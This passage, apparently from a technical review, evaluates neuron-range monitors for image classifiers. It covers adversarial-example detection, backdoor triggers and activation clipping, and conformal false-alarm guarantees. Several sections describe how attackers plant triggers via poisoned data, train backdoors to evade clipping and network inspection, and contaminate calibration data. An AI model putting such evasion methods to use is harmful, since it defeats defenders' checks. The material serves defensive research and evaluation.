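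The search makes the classifier impractical. Even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and no known method can reliably search all their combinations. Tramèr therefore offers the proof as a way to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and existing evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that exists, either the detector is a major breakthrough or it was not tested hard enough.

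#### Applying the argument to published claims

Many papers report only a false alarm rate and a miss rate. Tramèr turns these into a robustness claim with a simple bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + error rate on ordinary images)

The bound assumes that the three kinds of failure never overlap, so the robust accuracy a detector implies may be higher than the bound gives. Of 14 detectors published up to 2021, 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at a perturbation size of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

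Chen and colleagues report all the figures needed for this calculation but do not make it themselves. Their budget of 0.3 corresponds to a classifier that is robust at 0.15, or about 38/255.

| Network and check | Ordinary errors | False alarms | Misses | Implied robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, forward | 6.22% | 1.11% | 2.35% | 90.3% |
| GoogLeNet, forward | 7.15% | 2.52% | 0.00% | 90.3% |
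| DenseNet121, forward | 5.97% | 1.27% | 0.01% | 92.8% |
| ResNet50, backward | 6.22% | 6.11% | 0.01% | 87.7% |
| GoogLeNet, backward | 7.15% | 9.17% | 0.00% | 83.7% |
| DenseNet121, backward | 5.97% | 6.69% | 0.02% | 87.3% |

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached about 79% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 44% at 13/255. If OBSan's miss rates held against every possible attack, simple range checks would imply accuracies of 84% to 93% at almost three times the larger budget, which is very hard to believe. The miss rates are best read as results for PGD attacks on an unprotected network, not as a measure of security.

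The argument does not rule out a surprising claim, because nobody has proved that extra computing power cannot produce much more robust classifiers. The proof also needs a distance measure in which two steps of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of adjoining pixels changed, lacks this property, so the result does not cover patches.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 can be turned into a slow but robust detector at ε. Results from defences with mathematical guarantees give the argument some support. The best guaranteed classifier in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. In both cases, the detector tolerated changes about twice as large at similar accuracy, as the proof predicts,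 but had no further advantage.

The same test is useful for newer claims. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector that looks for inconsistent changes between layers, and it includes an adaptive attack. At a budget of 8/255 and a false alarm rate of 5%, it reports a robust accuracy of about 93% on CIFAR-10. If that figure does not already deduct the false alarms, deducting them leaves about 88%, and the network's ordinary errors would lower it further. The result may still be well above the 79% that Tramèr gives for classifiers at 4/255. Classifiers may have improved since 2021, and a better detector is possible, but independent researchers need to attack this one before anyone relies on the claim.

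### Do more checks make the attack harder?

Chen and colleagues expect OBSan to make adversarial examples much harder to produce, even if the attacker knows the recorded ranges. They reason that an attack then has to satisfy many constraints besides changing the label. The query test supports this for an attacker who doesn't know the ranges. At the large budget, the forward check raised the average number of queries from 2 to 20 and stopped most attacks.

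The number of constraints is a poor guide to how hard they are to satisfy, though. ResNet50 has 26,570 neurons with a range each, but an ordinary photograph already keeps nearly all of them within range, often with some margin. The attacker starts from such a photograph and only has to change the predicted label without pushing too many neurons out of range. In the earlier example with 400 features, the necessary shifts took up about 2.5% of each range. The threshold makes this easier because it tolerates some violations. The backward check adds only one constraint, that a single length must stay between two limits.

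How much harder the constraints make the attack depends on whether they conflict with changing the label. They would conflict if every input change that produced the wrong label also pushed many neurons out of range, but nothing in OBSan's design ensures this. For the detectors Carlini and Wagner re-tested, the extra constraints mostly made little difference to how much the attacker had to change the input.

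An adaptive test of the forward check could also give a falsely reassuring result. The violation count is a whole number that stays the same under most tiny changes to an image, so an attack that relies on its gradient would get no guidance and might fail even if another method could easily find suitable adversarial examples. The defences from 2018 had this problem. *Learning to Verify* (2026) therefore recommends using several different attacks and looking for signs that an attack failed for technical reasons. It also asks researchers to target each detector directly, confirm that the altered images stay within the budget, and report how often the attack fooled the classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026) likewise tests its detector with attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector.

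The most informative test of OBSan would measure the smallest change to an input that fools the network without raising an alarm, both with and without the checks. If an attacker who knows the ranges needs a change of 2/255 without the checks and 2.2/255 with them, the checks add almost nothing. If the attacker needs 16/255 with them, other defences or a person are more likely to notice the change. Until someone measures this, an owner can reasonably use the checks to catch careless attackers with ready-made tools, but should not count on them against an attacker who has studied the program.

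## Can range checks expose a backdoor planted in the model?

Many backdoor triggers push some neurons' activations well above the levels that ordinary images produce, so upper limits learned from clean images can expose them. In the main test of one such method, at most 3.4% of triggered images still got the attacker's label. However, the method needs clean calibration data, and some backdoors hardly raise any single activation.

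### How poisoned images plant a trigger

To plant a backdoor, an attacker puts a trigger on some images, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. For example, the attacker might use a 3-by-3 patch of coloured pixels as the trigger, paste it onto pictures of frogs, cats and ships, and label them all "truck". The patch is the only thing these pictures have in common, so the network learns to classify any image containing it as a truck.

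In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) planted such patches in CIFAR-10 classifiers using 500 poisoned images and 50,000 ordinary ones. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that get the attacker's label, averaged 99.9%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 91.6%, the same as without a backdoor, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

### Why triggers cause large activations

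A trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Wang and colleagues show this for a very simple network, in which each class score z is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose that after training, the score for each image's label is ahead of every other score by at least τ. Take a picture of a frog, x, and a copy with trigger v that the attacker has labelled "truck". Then

z_frog(x) − z_truck(x) ≥ τ

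z_truck(x + v) − z_frog(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels the frog and leaves

z_truck(v) − z_frog(v) ≥ 2τ

If τ is 5, the trigger alone must contribute at least 10 points, twice the lead that training guarantees for an ordinary picture. The effect is stronger in real networks because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while trucks vary in colour, angle and background, so the network overfits to the trigger.

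The calculation gives a minimum for the trigger's total effect on the scores, not for any single activation. One neuron could contribute all 10 points, or 100 neurons could contribute 0.1 each. A range check is much more likely to catch a trigger that works through one neuron.

MM-BD inspects a network before deployment and needs no clean images. For each class, it searches for the input that gives that class the largest possible lead over the others, then flags the network if one class's lead is unusually large. On CIFAR-10, it flagged between 77% and 100% of the backdoored networks, depending on the trigger, and 13% of the clean ones. It identifies the attacker's label but not the inputs that carry the trigger.

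### Learning an upper limit for each channel

To disarm the trigger, Wang and colleagues clip the activations. Like ReAct, they cap every activation that exceeds a limit, but each channel has its own limit. On CIFAR-10, they did this in three convolutional layers and learned the limits from 20 clean images per class by minimising

L = mean of (ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x))² + λ Σₗ ‖zₗ‖₂

Here g_c(x) is the original network's score for class c on a clean image x, ḡ_c(x) is the clipped network's score, and zₗ is the list of limits in layer l. The first term keeps the scores for clean images close to their original values, and the second pushes the limits down.

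The limits start so high that they clip nothing, and the program then lowers them in small steps. It increases λ to push the limits lower as long as the clipped network labels at least 95% of the clean images correctly, and reduces λ if accuracy falls below 95%.

A learned limit can be lower than the highest activation in the clean data. Suppose a channel's activation reaches 4 on clean images, but capping it at 1.5 barely changes the model's scores. A trigger that needs an activation of 3 would pass a check based on the recorded maximum, but a learned limit of 1.5 would weaken it.

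Clipping reduced the success rate of the patch attack from 99.9% to 1.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only one percentage point. Clipping failed against a faint chessboard pattern that brightens every second pixel by 3 of 255 steps, and this attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern raises activations only slightly above those for clean images, probably because it spreads its effect over many neurons.

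*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) independently tested the same clipping and got weaker results on CIFAR-10 networks. After clipping, a patch attack still succeeded 28% of the time when 10% of the training images were poisoned, and 11% of the time when 5% were. On CIFAR-100, attack success was below 1% in every test. The original experiment used far fewer poisoned images, which may explain part of the difference on CIFAR-10.

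### Comparing the original and clipped networks

Clipping changes the answer but does not raise an alarm. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, added a test that does. The program runs each input through both networks and calculates

S = m − m̄

where m is the predicted class's lead over the next-highest score in the original network, and m̄ is the same class's lead in the clipped one. For an ordinary truck, the leads might be 8 and 7.6, so S is 0.4. For a frog with the patch, "truck" might lead by 14 in the original network and trail by 3 in the clipped one, so S is 17.

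The program fits a bell curve to the values of S from the clean images and flags any input whose S falls in the top 0.5% of that curve. With a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is about 1.7.

If no activation exceeds its limit, the two networks do the same calculation and S is 0. The test is therefore a form of range check, but unlike OBSan's violation count, it weights violations by their effect on the answer.

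The 2023 method also learns its limits differently. It searches for inputs that give each class a very large lead in the clipped network, then adjusts the limits to shrink those leads, instead of penalising high limits directly. When the test flags an input, the program uses the clipped network's answer, excluding the original label. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, apparently with 50 clean images per class.

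| Trigger | No defence | 2022 clipping | 2023 clipping | 2023 clipping and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 99.26% | 81.77% | 26.19% | 0.45% |
| Small patch | 99.41% | 1.49% | 2.21% | 0.09% |
| Small patch, blended into the image | 95.08% | 3.45% | 4.00% | 1.24% |
| Slight warping of the image | 96.25% | 9.85% | 4.24% | 2.66% |
| Different pattern for each image | 94.26% | 1.57% | 1.70% | 3.37% |
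| Small patch, no false labels | 94.13% | 1.79% | 1.74% | 0.01% |

In the last row, the attacker put the patch only on images that already belonged to the target class. The new limits helped mainly against the chessboard, though results there varied widely between networks. The test produced most of the further improvement on the chessboard.

Wang and colleagues plot the detection results as curves without stating rates, but the table allows an estimate. A flagged input cannot keep its original label, so the test must have missed nearly all the triggered images that still got the attacker's label. This implies that it missed at most about 3.6% of the images on which the trigger had worked.

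The test raised more false alarms than intended. A false alarm on a correctly labelled image always causes an error, because the program rules out the correct label. In networks without a backdoor, accuracy fell from 91.41% to 88.99%, so the test must have flagged at least 2.4% of ordinary images, nearly five times the 0.5% target. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set may not give an accurate curve.

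They also tested the method on CIFAR-100, a reduced version of ImageNet and German traffic signs, with far fewer clean images. The patch attack never succeeded on any of the three, but the chessboard attack still succeeded 6.85% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 17.95% on traffic signs.

### Attackers who know about the limits

Someone who sells a finished model controls its whole training and can try to hide the backdoor from the check. In an adaptive test by Wang and colleagues, the attacker knew the defence and had the same clean images as the defender. During training, the attacker penalised activations that exceeded the limits when the trigger was present. The table shows the results as the attacker increased the penalty.

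| Penalty weight | Accuracy without defence | Attack success, clipping only | Attack success, clipping and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.03% | 2.48% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 88.68% | 15.76% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 82.33% | 39.40% | 5.57% |
| 10 | 77.77% | 53.08% | 2.28% |

The attacker could defeat clipping about half the time, but only with a network so inaccurate that a buyer might reject it. The test still caught most triggered images. But the experiment used only the small patch, which normally causes very large activations. A faint trigger such as the chessboard would have been a harder case, because its activations are already close to ordinary ones.

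MM-BD's inspection of whole networks was easier to evade. An attacker avoided detection by training the network to even out the classes' leads, with 96% attack success and 88.75% accuracy. The paper's reviewers raised this weakness as a concern. When Wang and colleagues tried clipping on networks from a simpler version of this attack, attack success fell to 2.3%.

### When the calibration data contain the trigger

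OBSan records its ranges from the training data, where an attacker puts poisoned images. Suppose a class has 5,000 training images, and 10 of them (0.2%) carry the trigger. One neuron never exceeds 4 on the ordinary images but reaches 12 on the triggered ones. The recorded maximum is then 12, so the neuron causes no violation when the trigger appears after deployment.

A limit at the 99th percentile excludes the 50 highest values, 10 from poisoned images and 40 from ordinary ones. The limit might then be about 3.5. The trigger's activation of 12 is now far outside the range, but 40 of the ordinary images (0.8%) also exceed the limit.

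With percentile limits on every neuron of ResNet50, an ordinary image would cause about 213 violations on average. A trigger that pushes 30 neurons out of range could go unnoticed among these violations, even if each of the 30 activations is more than three times its limit. The check should therefore also measure how far activations exceed their limits.

Real attacks can involve many more poisoned images. If the attacker in the 500-image patch attack added them to the 5,000 real trucks, about 9% of the images labelled "truck" would carry the trigger. A 99th-percentile limit for that class would probably fall among the triggered activations and let the patch through. The same images make up just under 1% of the data across all ten classes, so a single limit for all ten might still exclude them, but only narrowly. Separate ranges for each class are therefore easier to contaminate, because the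 poisoned images are concentrated in one class.

It is safest to set the limits with images from a source the attacker could not reach. The clipping experiments suggest that a few hundred images may be enough. Checking the training data by eye is less reliable, since a person could easily miss a faint chessboard pattern.

Xu and colleagues instead look for clean images within the poisoned training set, selecting those in each class with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the network's output fits the label. With 10% of the training data poisoned by a patch, the attack still succeeded 28.13% of the time after clipping based on these images. This is almost the same as the 28.07% they measured for MM-BD's clipping, which uses separate clean images.

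Selecting images by low loss is risky, though, because a backdoored network may fit triggered images very well. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another defence that treats low loss during training as a sign of poisoning. When Xu and colleagues selected more images for their full method, which also retrains the last layer, attack success fell and then rose again. They think the larger selections included more poisoned images.

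### Backdoors that keep activations ordinary

Large activations are still common in the backdoors that researchers usually test. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, concludes that inspecting activations is powerful when its assumptions hold, for example that the backdoor acts through a few neurons. Xu, Liu and colleagues found neurons that react unusually strongly to the trigger in common backdoors, but they also built a backdoor that spreads its effect across the network and keeps accuracy high. They did not test it against the activation limits of Wang and colleagues, so it is unclear whether those limits would catch it.

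Making a backdoor less conspicuous can reduce a network's accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested an attack on CIFAR-10 that made the features of triggered images resemble those of ordinary ones. The attack succeeded 80.84% of the time, but the network's accuracy was only 75.58%, a loss similar to that in the adaptive test of clipping. The paper's defence cut attack success to 1.90%, but it changes how the network trains, so this result does not show that a range check would have caught the attack.

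Range checks may be unable to detect some backdoors, even in principle. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. It proves that whoever trains such a network can plant a backdoor that no inspection of the finished weights can reliably detect. Adding a secret pattern to an input changes the input substantially but barely changes the first layer's output. All later activations then stay close to those of the original input, so a range check would have almost nothing to detect. The proof does not cover ordinary image classifiers, whose first layers are trained, and the attacker must control the training process rather than just poison the data.

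## How many false alarms should an operator expect, and what can be guaranteed?

In tests on ordinary photographs, OBSan's forward check raised a false alarm for about 1% to 3% of images and its backward check for about 5% to 9%. An operator can hold the rate to a chosen target by setting the alarm threshold on images not used in training, but only while new inputs resemble those images. Limiting misses is harder because it requires examples of the unwanted inputs or assumptions about them. If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even when the false alarm rate is low.

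### Why one violation is weak evidence

If a new ordinary image and the n calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the probability that the new image pushes a given neuron above its recorded maximum is at most 1/(n + 1).

Chen and colleagues do not apply this rule to OBSan. With 50,000 calibration images and one range for each of ResNet50's 26,570 neurons, the rule gives an average of up to 0.53 violations per ordinary image. If each of the ten classes has its own ranges, only 5,000 images set each range, and the average rises to 26,570/5,001, or about 5.3. Checking the recorded minimum as well can double both averages.

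These averages do not determine how many images have a violation. If violations were independent, an average of 0.53 per image would mean at least one violation in 41% of ordinary images, and an average of 5.3 would mean at least one in 99.5%. In practice neurons vary together, so one oddly lit photograph might cause 53 violations and the next 99 none.

Raising an alarm at the first violation is more reasonable for a small layer, and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues does this. Suppose each class had one box. With 40 neurons and about 6,000 training digits per class, a new digit would exceed a recorded maximum at most 0.7% of the time. With 84 neurons and 1,000 images per class, the limit would be 8.4%. The traffic-sign classes that Henzinger and colleagues used had fewer than 1,000 images each, which helps explain why they had to enlarge the boxes.

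### What the tests measured

The table compares the false alarm rates of OBSan's forward check and the coverage detector, which also uses neuron ranges, with the expected number of violations at both ends of the ranges. The comparison assumes one range per neuron for all classes.

| Network | Neurons | Expected violations per image | False alarms, coverage detector | False alarms, forward check |
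|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 7,162 | up to 0.29 | 31.55% | 2.52% |
| DenseNet121 | 10,250 | up to 0.41 | 38.65% | 1.27% |
| ResNet50 | 26,570 | up to 1.06 | 52.62% | 1.11% |

Chen and colleagues do not give the coverage detector's exact alarm rule. If it flags every image with at least one violation, its false alarm rate should rise with the number of neurons, as it does here. But GoogLeNet's rate is slightly above the limit for such a rule. The share of images with a violation cannot exceed the average number of violations per image, which is at most 0.29 if the images are exchangeable. The excess may arise because the network was trained on the calibration images, so new photographs leave the ranges more often than the formula allows.

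The forward check's false alarm rate did not rise with the number of neurons, because its threshold comes from each network's own violation counts. But the owner can't use the threshold to set a particular false alarm rate, since the same setting gave 1.11% on one network and 2.52% on another.

The summary figures in the OBSan paper need some care. Its introduction gives a false positive rate of less than 1.2%, but only the forward check on ResNet50 achieved that in the main test. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 4.2%, which matches the results after Chen and colleagues had applied their recommended changes to make the checks faster:

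| Network | Forward, original | Forward, faster | Backward, original | Backward, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.11% | 1.40% | 6.11% | 6.31% |
| GoogLeNet | 2.52% | 2.41% | 9.17% | 9.38% |
| DenseNet121 | 1.27% | 1.21% | 6.69% | 4.72% |
| Average | 1.63% | 1.67% | 7.32% | 6.80% |

Chen and colleagues also combined the two checks so that either could raise the alarm, but did not report how often the combination flags ordinary images. It must flag at least as many as the backward check alone and at most the sum of what the two checks flag separately, so the average false alarm rate for the faster versions lies between 6.8% and 8.5%. An owner who wants the extra protection against attacks therefore gets at least four times as many false alarms as with the forward check alone.

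### Training images make poor calibration data

The owner calibrates the backward check on training images, setting its limits at the 1st and 99.5th percentiles of their gradient lengths, so 1.5% of those images fall outside the range by design. The original version of the check flagged 6.11% to 9.17% of new photographs from the same collection, four to six times the expected share.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. If the calibration set was 5,000 images, random variation would typically move the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The gap probably arose because the network had been trained on the calibration images. A network is usually more confident about images it has trained on, and the gradient length depends on confidence. A new photograph on which the network is less confident can therefore have a gradient length below the lower limit.

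Some of these alarms may still be useful if they catch photographs that ResNet50 mislabelled. It mislabelled 6.22% of the test photographs and the backward check flagged 6.11%, so the two groups could overlap substantially. Chen and colleagues count every alarm on an ordinary photograph as false, even if ResNet50's label was wrong, and do not report the overlap. An owner with labelled test images could easily measure this overlap.

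### Setting a threshold for a chosen rate

Conformal methods use the ranks of held-out scores to set a threshold with a known false alarm rate. For a range check, the procedure has three steps:

1. Set aside n ordinary inputs that had no role in training the network or setting the ranges.
2. Calculate a score for each, such as the violation count, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target false alarm rate α, take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Raise the alarm for any higher score.

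With 999 held-out images and a target of 1%, the threshold is the held-out score at position 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, counting from the lowest. A new ordinary image is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks among the combined scores. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, so the false alarm rate is at most 1%. Violation counts are whole numbers, so they will often tie, but ties can only lower the rate.

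The method works for any score and needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. A threshold of three standard deviations excludes 0.3% of values only if they are normally distributed. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious alternative because it holds for every distribution. But it guarantees only that no more than 1/9 of the values, or 11%, lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Guaranteeing 0.3% would require limits about 18 standard deviations from the mean, which would let many unwanted inputs through.

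Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same idea as a number for each input. For a score that is high when an input is unusual, it is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of the 999 held-out images have at least as many violations as the new image, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Raising an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.01 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1%. With n held-out images, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1% needs at least 99 images, and a target of 0.01% needs at least 9,999.

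#### An unlucky calibration set

The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one. If the scores have no ties, the true false alarm rate with 999 images will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and it will exceed 1% for about 46% of operators. Using the 995th score as the threshold reduces that chance to about 3%, but the check will miss more unwanted inputs.

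Holding out more images also keeps the true false-alarm rate closer to its target. At a 1% target, the rate typically varies by 0.3 percentage points with 999 held-out images, but by only 0.1 points with 9,999. Bates and colleagues provide a version of p that is valid at every threshold at once, with a probability the operator chooses in advance, so the operator can try several thresholds without losing the guarantee.

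Sharing one calibration set causes a further problem when an operator tests whether a whole day's inputs look ordinary. Fisher's method, which combines the inputs' p values into one test, assumes that they are independent, but an unlucky calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary days flags 20.5% of them. Raising the test's critical value corrects this.

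#### Video needs a different unit

A false alarm rate per image can be misleading for a camera that runs continuously. At ten images per second, a rate of 1% means one false alarm every ten seconds on average, although similar images in a row may cause alarms in bursts. This similarity also weakens the calibration, because 999 consecutive images from one drive cover only one road and one kind of weather, and so contain much less information than 999 from separate drives.

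One solution is to calibrate on whole runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. It uses held-out successful runs to set a threshold that changes over time, because the score naturally changes as a task progresses. This guarantees a limit on the share of successful runs with any false alarm. A car's operator could use the same approach to limit false alarms per journey.

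### What happens when the inputs change?

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, and a new camera can break it. Suppose that 1% of ordinary images from the old camera cause more than 61 violations and 6% cause more than 51. If the new camera's noise adds ten violations to every image, a threshold of 61 will flag 6% of ordinary images instead of 1%, even if the network still labels all of them correctly.

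A change can also reduce the number of alarms the operator sees. If a dirty lens blurs every image, activations in the first layers may weaken and cause fewer violations, even though the network might be making more mistakes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several common causes of such shifts. Camera mountings loosen and vibrate, rain or fog exceeds what the designers expected, and a network trained on daytime images has to work at night. Developers may also collect too few examples of situations that are rare or dangerous to record, so the calibration data already differ from real use on the first day.

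New users can have the same effect. If a plant-recognition app becomes popular in another climate, people there may photograph plants and soils that don't appear in the calibration images. Even if the mix of inputs stays the same, the guarantee covers the overall false alarm rate, not the rate for each group of users. An overall rate of 1% could mean 10% for a group that sends 5% of the images and about 0.5% for everyone else. An operator who cares about a particular group should measure its rate separately.

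A rise in the alarm rate is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. An increase from 1% to 3% may come from an attack or from a new camera. Someone has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs before deciding whether to recalibrate. Otherwise the operator may add attacks to the calibration data and cause the check to accept them.

Frequent recalibration also creates more chances for an error. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) addresses this for language models that look up documents before they answer. Its method provides a single false alarm guarantee that covers a whole period of use, even as operators change the model, the documents or the threshold. Operators must calibrate and certify each new version before using it, and divide a fixed error budget among all attempts. In one test, the monitor raised an alarm for every shift that an audit had found harmful and for none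 of the harmless ones. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure with range checks.

### Widening the ranges for small changes

Slight variations in ordinary inputs cause some false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem with a small vehicle on a laboratory race track. The network had been trained on enough data to steer the vehicle, but minor changes in the light during the day still set off the monitor. Cheng considers a false alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

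His solution is to calculate in advance how much small changes to the input could change each neuron's activation. For every training image, the method lets each input value rise or fall by up to Δ and computes lower and upper bounds on each activation. The neuron's range then runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound across all training images.

For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and a training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, so the activation is 0.7. If Δ is 0.1, the lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. An ordinary monitor would record 0.7 for this image, whereas the robust monitor records the interval from 0.4 to 1.0.

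The program repeats this calculation for each layer, using the previous layer's intervals as inputs. The intervals can become much wider than necessary because the method ignores relations between neurons. For example, if two neurons always output the same value, their difference is 0, but if the program tracks only that each output lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it calculates an interval from −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. Cheng's method can therefore start from a later layer and allow changes of up to Δ in that layer's outputs, so that the intervals pass through fewer layers.

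The same approach works for on-off patterns. The monitor records a one if a neuron's interval lies entirely above the switching point, records a zero if it lies entirely below, and accepts either value if the interval crosses that point. When two neurons' intervals cross it, one training image adds four patterns instead of one.

Cheng proves that the robust monitor never raises an alarm for an input that differs from some training image by at most Δ in every value. In the track test, switching to this monitor reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images per second, that would be one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate. The results are promising, but Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and gives no exact detection rates.

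The proof covers only inputs close to a training image, so it does not limit the false alarm rate on new scenes. If Δ applies to the pixels, the proof also guarantees that an adversarial example made by changing a training image by at most Δ will never set off the alarm, even if the network mislabels it. A larger Δ allows an attacker to make larger changes without being detected.

Wide ranges can make a monitor almost useless. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised any alarm. The false alarm rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a monitor by.

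### Can the ranges ever be complete?

Henzinger and colleagues prove that their box monitor never rejects an input used to build it. They also prove that it raises no false alarms once its boxes have converged, meaning that no new input of a known class would enlarge them. Even then, the monitor can accept a wrong prediction.

No test can confirm that the boxes have converged, because the next image might still enlarge them. But if 10,000 new images do not enlarge them, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of similar images would. This is a useful limit on the false alarm rate.

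The boxes converge slowly with more data. Expected violations are proportional to 1/(n + 1), so ten times as many images reduce them only about tenfold, and never to zero. For ResNet50 with one range per neuron, going from 50,000 to 500,000 images would lower expected violations from 0.53 to 0.05 per image.

Henzinger and colleagues suggest interpreting false alarms before convergence by how far the input lies from the box. If it lies just outside, the box is probably too tight and the operator can enlarge it. If it lies far outside, the network has processed it differently from every training image, and the monitor probably needs more data. But an unwanted input can also lie far outside, so the operator must first confirm that the alarm was false.

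### Why misses are harder to limit

A conformal threshold on ordinary inputs limits only false alarms, and a detector that never raised an alarm would meet any such limit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) guarantees a low false alarm rate for its failure detector, but not that the detector will catch failures, because that would require failure data or an assumption about what failures look like.

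An operator who has examples of unwanted inputs can calibrate a monitor on them to limit misses instead of false alarms. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrated a monitor on 50 runs that became unsafe and tested it on 500 others. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 examples, the method cannot usefully guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%. For a range check, the operator could calibrate on images with noisy patches to limit misses on similar damage.

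This guarantee requires future unwanted inputs to be exchangeable with the examples. That assumption may be reasonable for a known sensor fault, but not for an attacker, who can look for an attack unlike any of the examples.

#### Limits on learning from ordinary data

Learning theory supports the same distinction. Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs when it is trained only on ordinary ones, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and extended the analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In this theory, the task is learnable if a single training method gets ever closer to the best available detector as training data increase, for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration.

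One obstacle to guaranteeing detection is that ordinary and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a network recognises wolves, and photographs of huskies are unfamiliar inputs. Some pictures could show either animal. The best detector accepts these pictures as wolves if huskies are rare and flags them if huskies are common. The training data contain only wolves in both cases, so the training method cannot use them to determine which detector is better. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs is possible.

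Removing the overlap does not always make the task learnable. For detectors based on fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, it does so if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are far too many possible images for the result to provide a practical guarantee.

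Fang and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the ordinary ones in both content and style. This shows that a suitable method exists, but not that range checks are one. OBSan missed most chest X-rays, even though they differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work in every situation.

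### How many alarms are true?

The value of an alarm also depends on how common unwanted inputs are. If a share π of all inputs are attacks, f is the false alarm rate and m is the miss rate, then

share of alarms that are true = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

With the recommended settings, Chen and colleagues' forward check had an average false alarm rate of 1.67% and missed an average of 1.77% of adversarial examples. Their backward check had an average false alarm rate of 6.80% and missed 3.21%. The table shows what these rates would mean when attacks make up different shares of the inputs.

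| Attacks among all inputs | True alarms, forward check | True alarms, backward check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 87% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the forward check raises about 167 false alarms on the 9,999 ordinary inputs and catches the attack 98% of the time, which is about 170 false alarms for every true one. The backward check raises about 700.

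Catching more attacks would barely help, because even a perfect detection rate would leave 167 false alarms for each attack. For half of the alarms to be real attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The miss rates are also optimistic, since the attacks tested made large changes to the image and were not designed to evade the check.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to limit the expected share of alarms that are false, known as the false discovery rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this, sorts the p values of a batch of N inputs. For a limit q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p value is at most kq/N, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p values. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds on average even though the inputs share a calibration set.

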